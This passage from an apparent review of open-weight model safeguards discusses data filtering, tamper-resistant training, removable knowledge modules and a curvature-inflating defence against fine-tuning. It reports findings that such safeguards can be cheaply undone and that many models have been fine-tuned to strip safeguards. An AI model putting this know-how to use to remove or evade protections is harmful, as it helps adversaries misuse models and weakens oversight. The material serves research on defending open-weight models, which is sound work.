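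Two papers from October 2026 are less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering selectively weakened models that predict protein sequences, but that further training restored the lost performance for at most about $80 in computing. It put the computing cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard at under $100. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) retested the published *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model's advantage in resistance could disappear or reverse. Its training runs were far shorter than 10,000 steps, so the result may not hold over longer training. The result still undermines the assumption that a model must be slow to learn something merely because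 it has never seen it.

Both cost estimates assume the person already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding that text to be the real obstacle, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can cheaply run thousands more. The datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. For protein models the obstacle is much smaller, because most of the relevant data is public.

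### What trusted users lose

Filtering takes knowledge from honest users too, and the loss spreads to related subjects. In the table above, every method that weakened a model's knowledge of medicine also weakened its knowledge of biology.

Roland and colleagues propose a way to give trusted users a fuller model without a second training run. They add a small module to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject. One of their four test subjects was Lisp, a little-used programming language. Training on Lisp code always changes the Lisp modules but changes the shared part of the network only about half the time. Most of the knowledge of Lisp therefore collects in its modules, which the developer can remove after training. A developer could publish the model without certain modules and offer the complete version to customers whose identity it has checked. Unlike a keyed model, the published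 file wouldn't contain the withheld modules.

In a model with 800 million parameters, this method came close to matching five separately filtered models, with about a fifth of their combined training compute. It also worked better than filtering when labels were poor. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the model without its modules did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model, whose training data still included the unlabelled documents on those subjects. But they tested resistance to further training with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. The modules also can't cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily.

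### Resistance to correction

People sometimes have good reason to change a published model, and tamper resistance can get in their way. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, designed a defence that slows all further training, whatever its aim. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the steps must be smaller where the loss curves more sharply. If L is the sharpest curvature, the standard safe choice is

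`step size = 1 / L`

The defence rewrites the weights to make L much larger without changing the model's answers. If L rises 1,000-fold, each training step has to be 1,000 times smaller, and training may make no practical progress. This hinders both the clerk, who trains the model on plain letters, and the agent, who trains it on rambling ones.

The researchers think their defence could be useful against accidental misuse, but they prove that someone who knows enough about such defences can undo them with modest resources. That knowledge would help the clerk as much as the agent, if she had it. A small housing office with no specialist might be unable to fix the model's faults, while a better-informed adversary could retrain his copy.

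A defence that resisted only harmful changes would avoid this problem, but it would have to distinguish them from useful ones. Suppose the association has trained its model to keep the deadline in the first line and to resist training that would move it. A new law then requires letters to open with three paragraphs on tenants' rights. The clerk now needs to train the model on letters with the deadline in the fourth paragraph, which the model will resist. Elasticity, the tendency of models to return to their pretrained behaviour, could make her correction even less durable.

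The association can go back to a copy it saved before adding the resistance, but a housing office that only downloaded the finished model can't. The association could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't withdraw the old one, so the agent could keep whichever suited him. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release for this reason. A developer first gives access to a few users, then widens it gradually while it can still fix the problems they find.

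Filtering interferes less with this kind of correction. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others normally. The model trained without medical tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever declined the others. The document-filtered model did badly, declining ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. An overseer could probably teach such a model to decline the whole subject, but not to treat neurology one way and infectious disease another.

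### Who a higher price stops

Whether a higher price helps the supervisor depends on who can pay it. In the example below, all the figures are invented. Four parties want to retrain the same published model, and each goes ahead if the price is within its budget and below what it expects to gain. The price is

`price = computing cost × resistance factor + cost of training text`

The computing needed to redirect a model with no special resistance costs £50, and a defence raises that 20-fold, to £1,000. Suitable training text is free unless experts have to write it, in which case it costs £15,000.

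| Party | Budget | Expected gain | No resistance, free text (£50) | Resistance, free text (£1,000) | Resistance, costly text (£16,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk on her own | £300 | £2,000 | Goes ahead | Stops | Stops |
| Letting agent | £3,000 | £5,000 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stops |
| Association of 100 housing offices | £40,000 | £60,000 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Large dishonest landlord | £100,000 | £80,000 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

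At £1,000 the defence does harm, because it stops the clerk but not the agent. At £16,000 it stops the agent, while the association can still correct the model for £160 per office. It does not stop the landlord, who has more money than either.

Most of the £16,000 is for text. Doubling the resistance factor would add only £1,000, but if someone published suitable text for free, the price would fall back to £1,000 and the agent could afford it again. He would probably face the lower price, since he can easily write a hundred letters with buried deadlines himself. The higher price is more realistic for specialised scientific knowledge, where good training text is hard to find or produce.

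The barrier also depends on every adversary paying separately for retraining. The association's offices share the cost of one retrained model, and adversaries can do the same. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. If the landlord retrains the letter-writing model and posts the result online, the agent can download it for free, however much the landlord spent.
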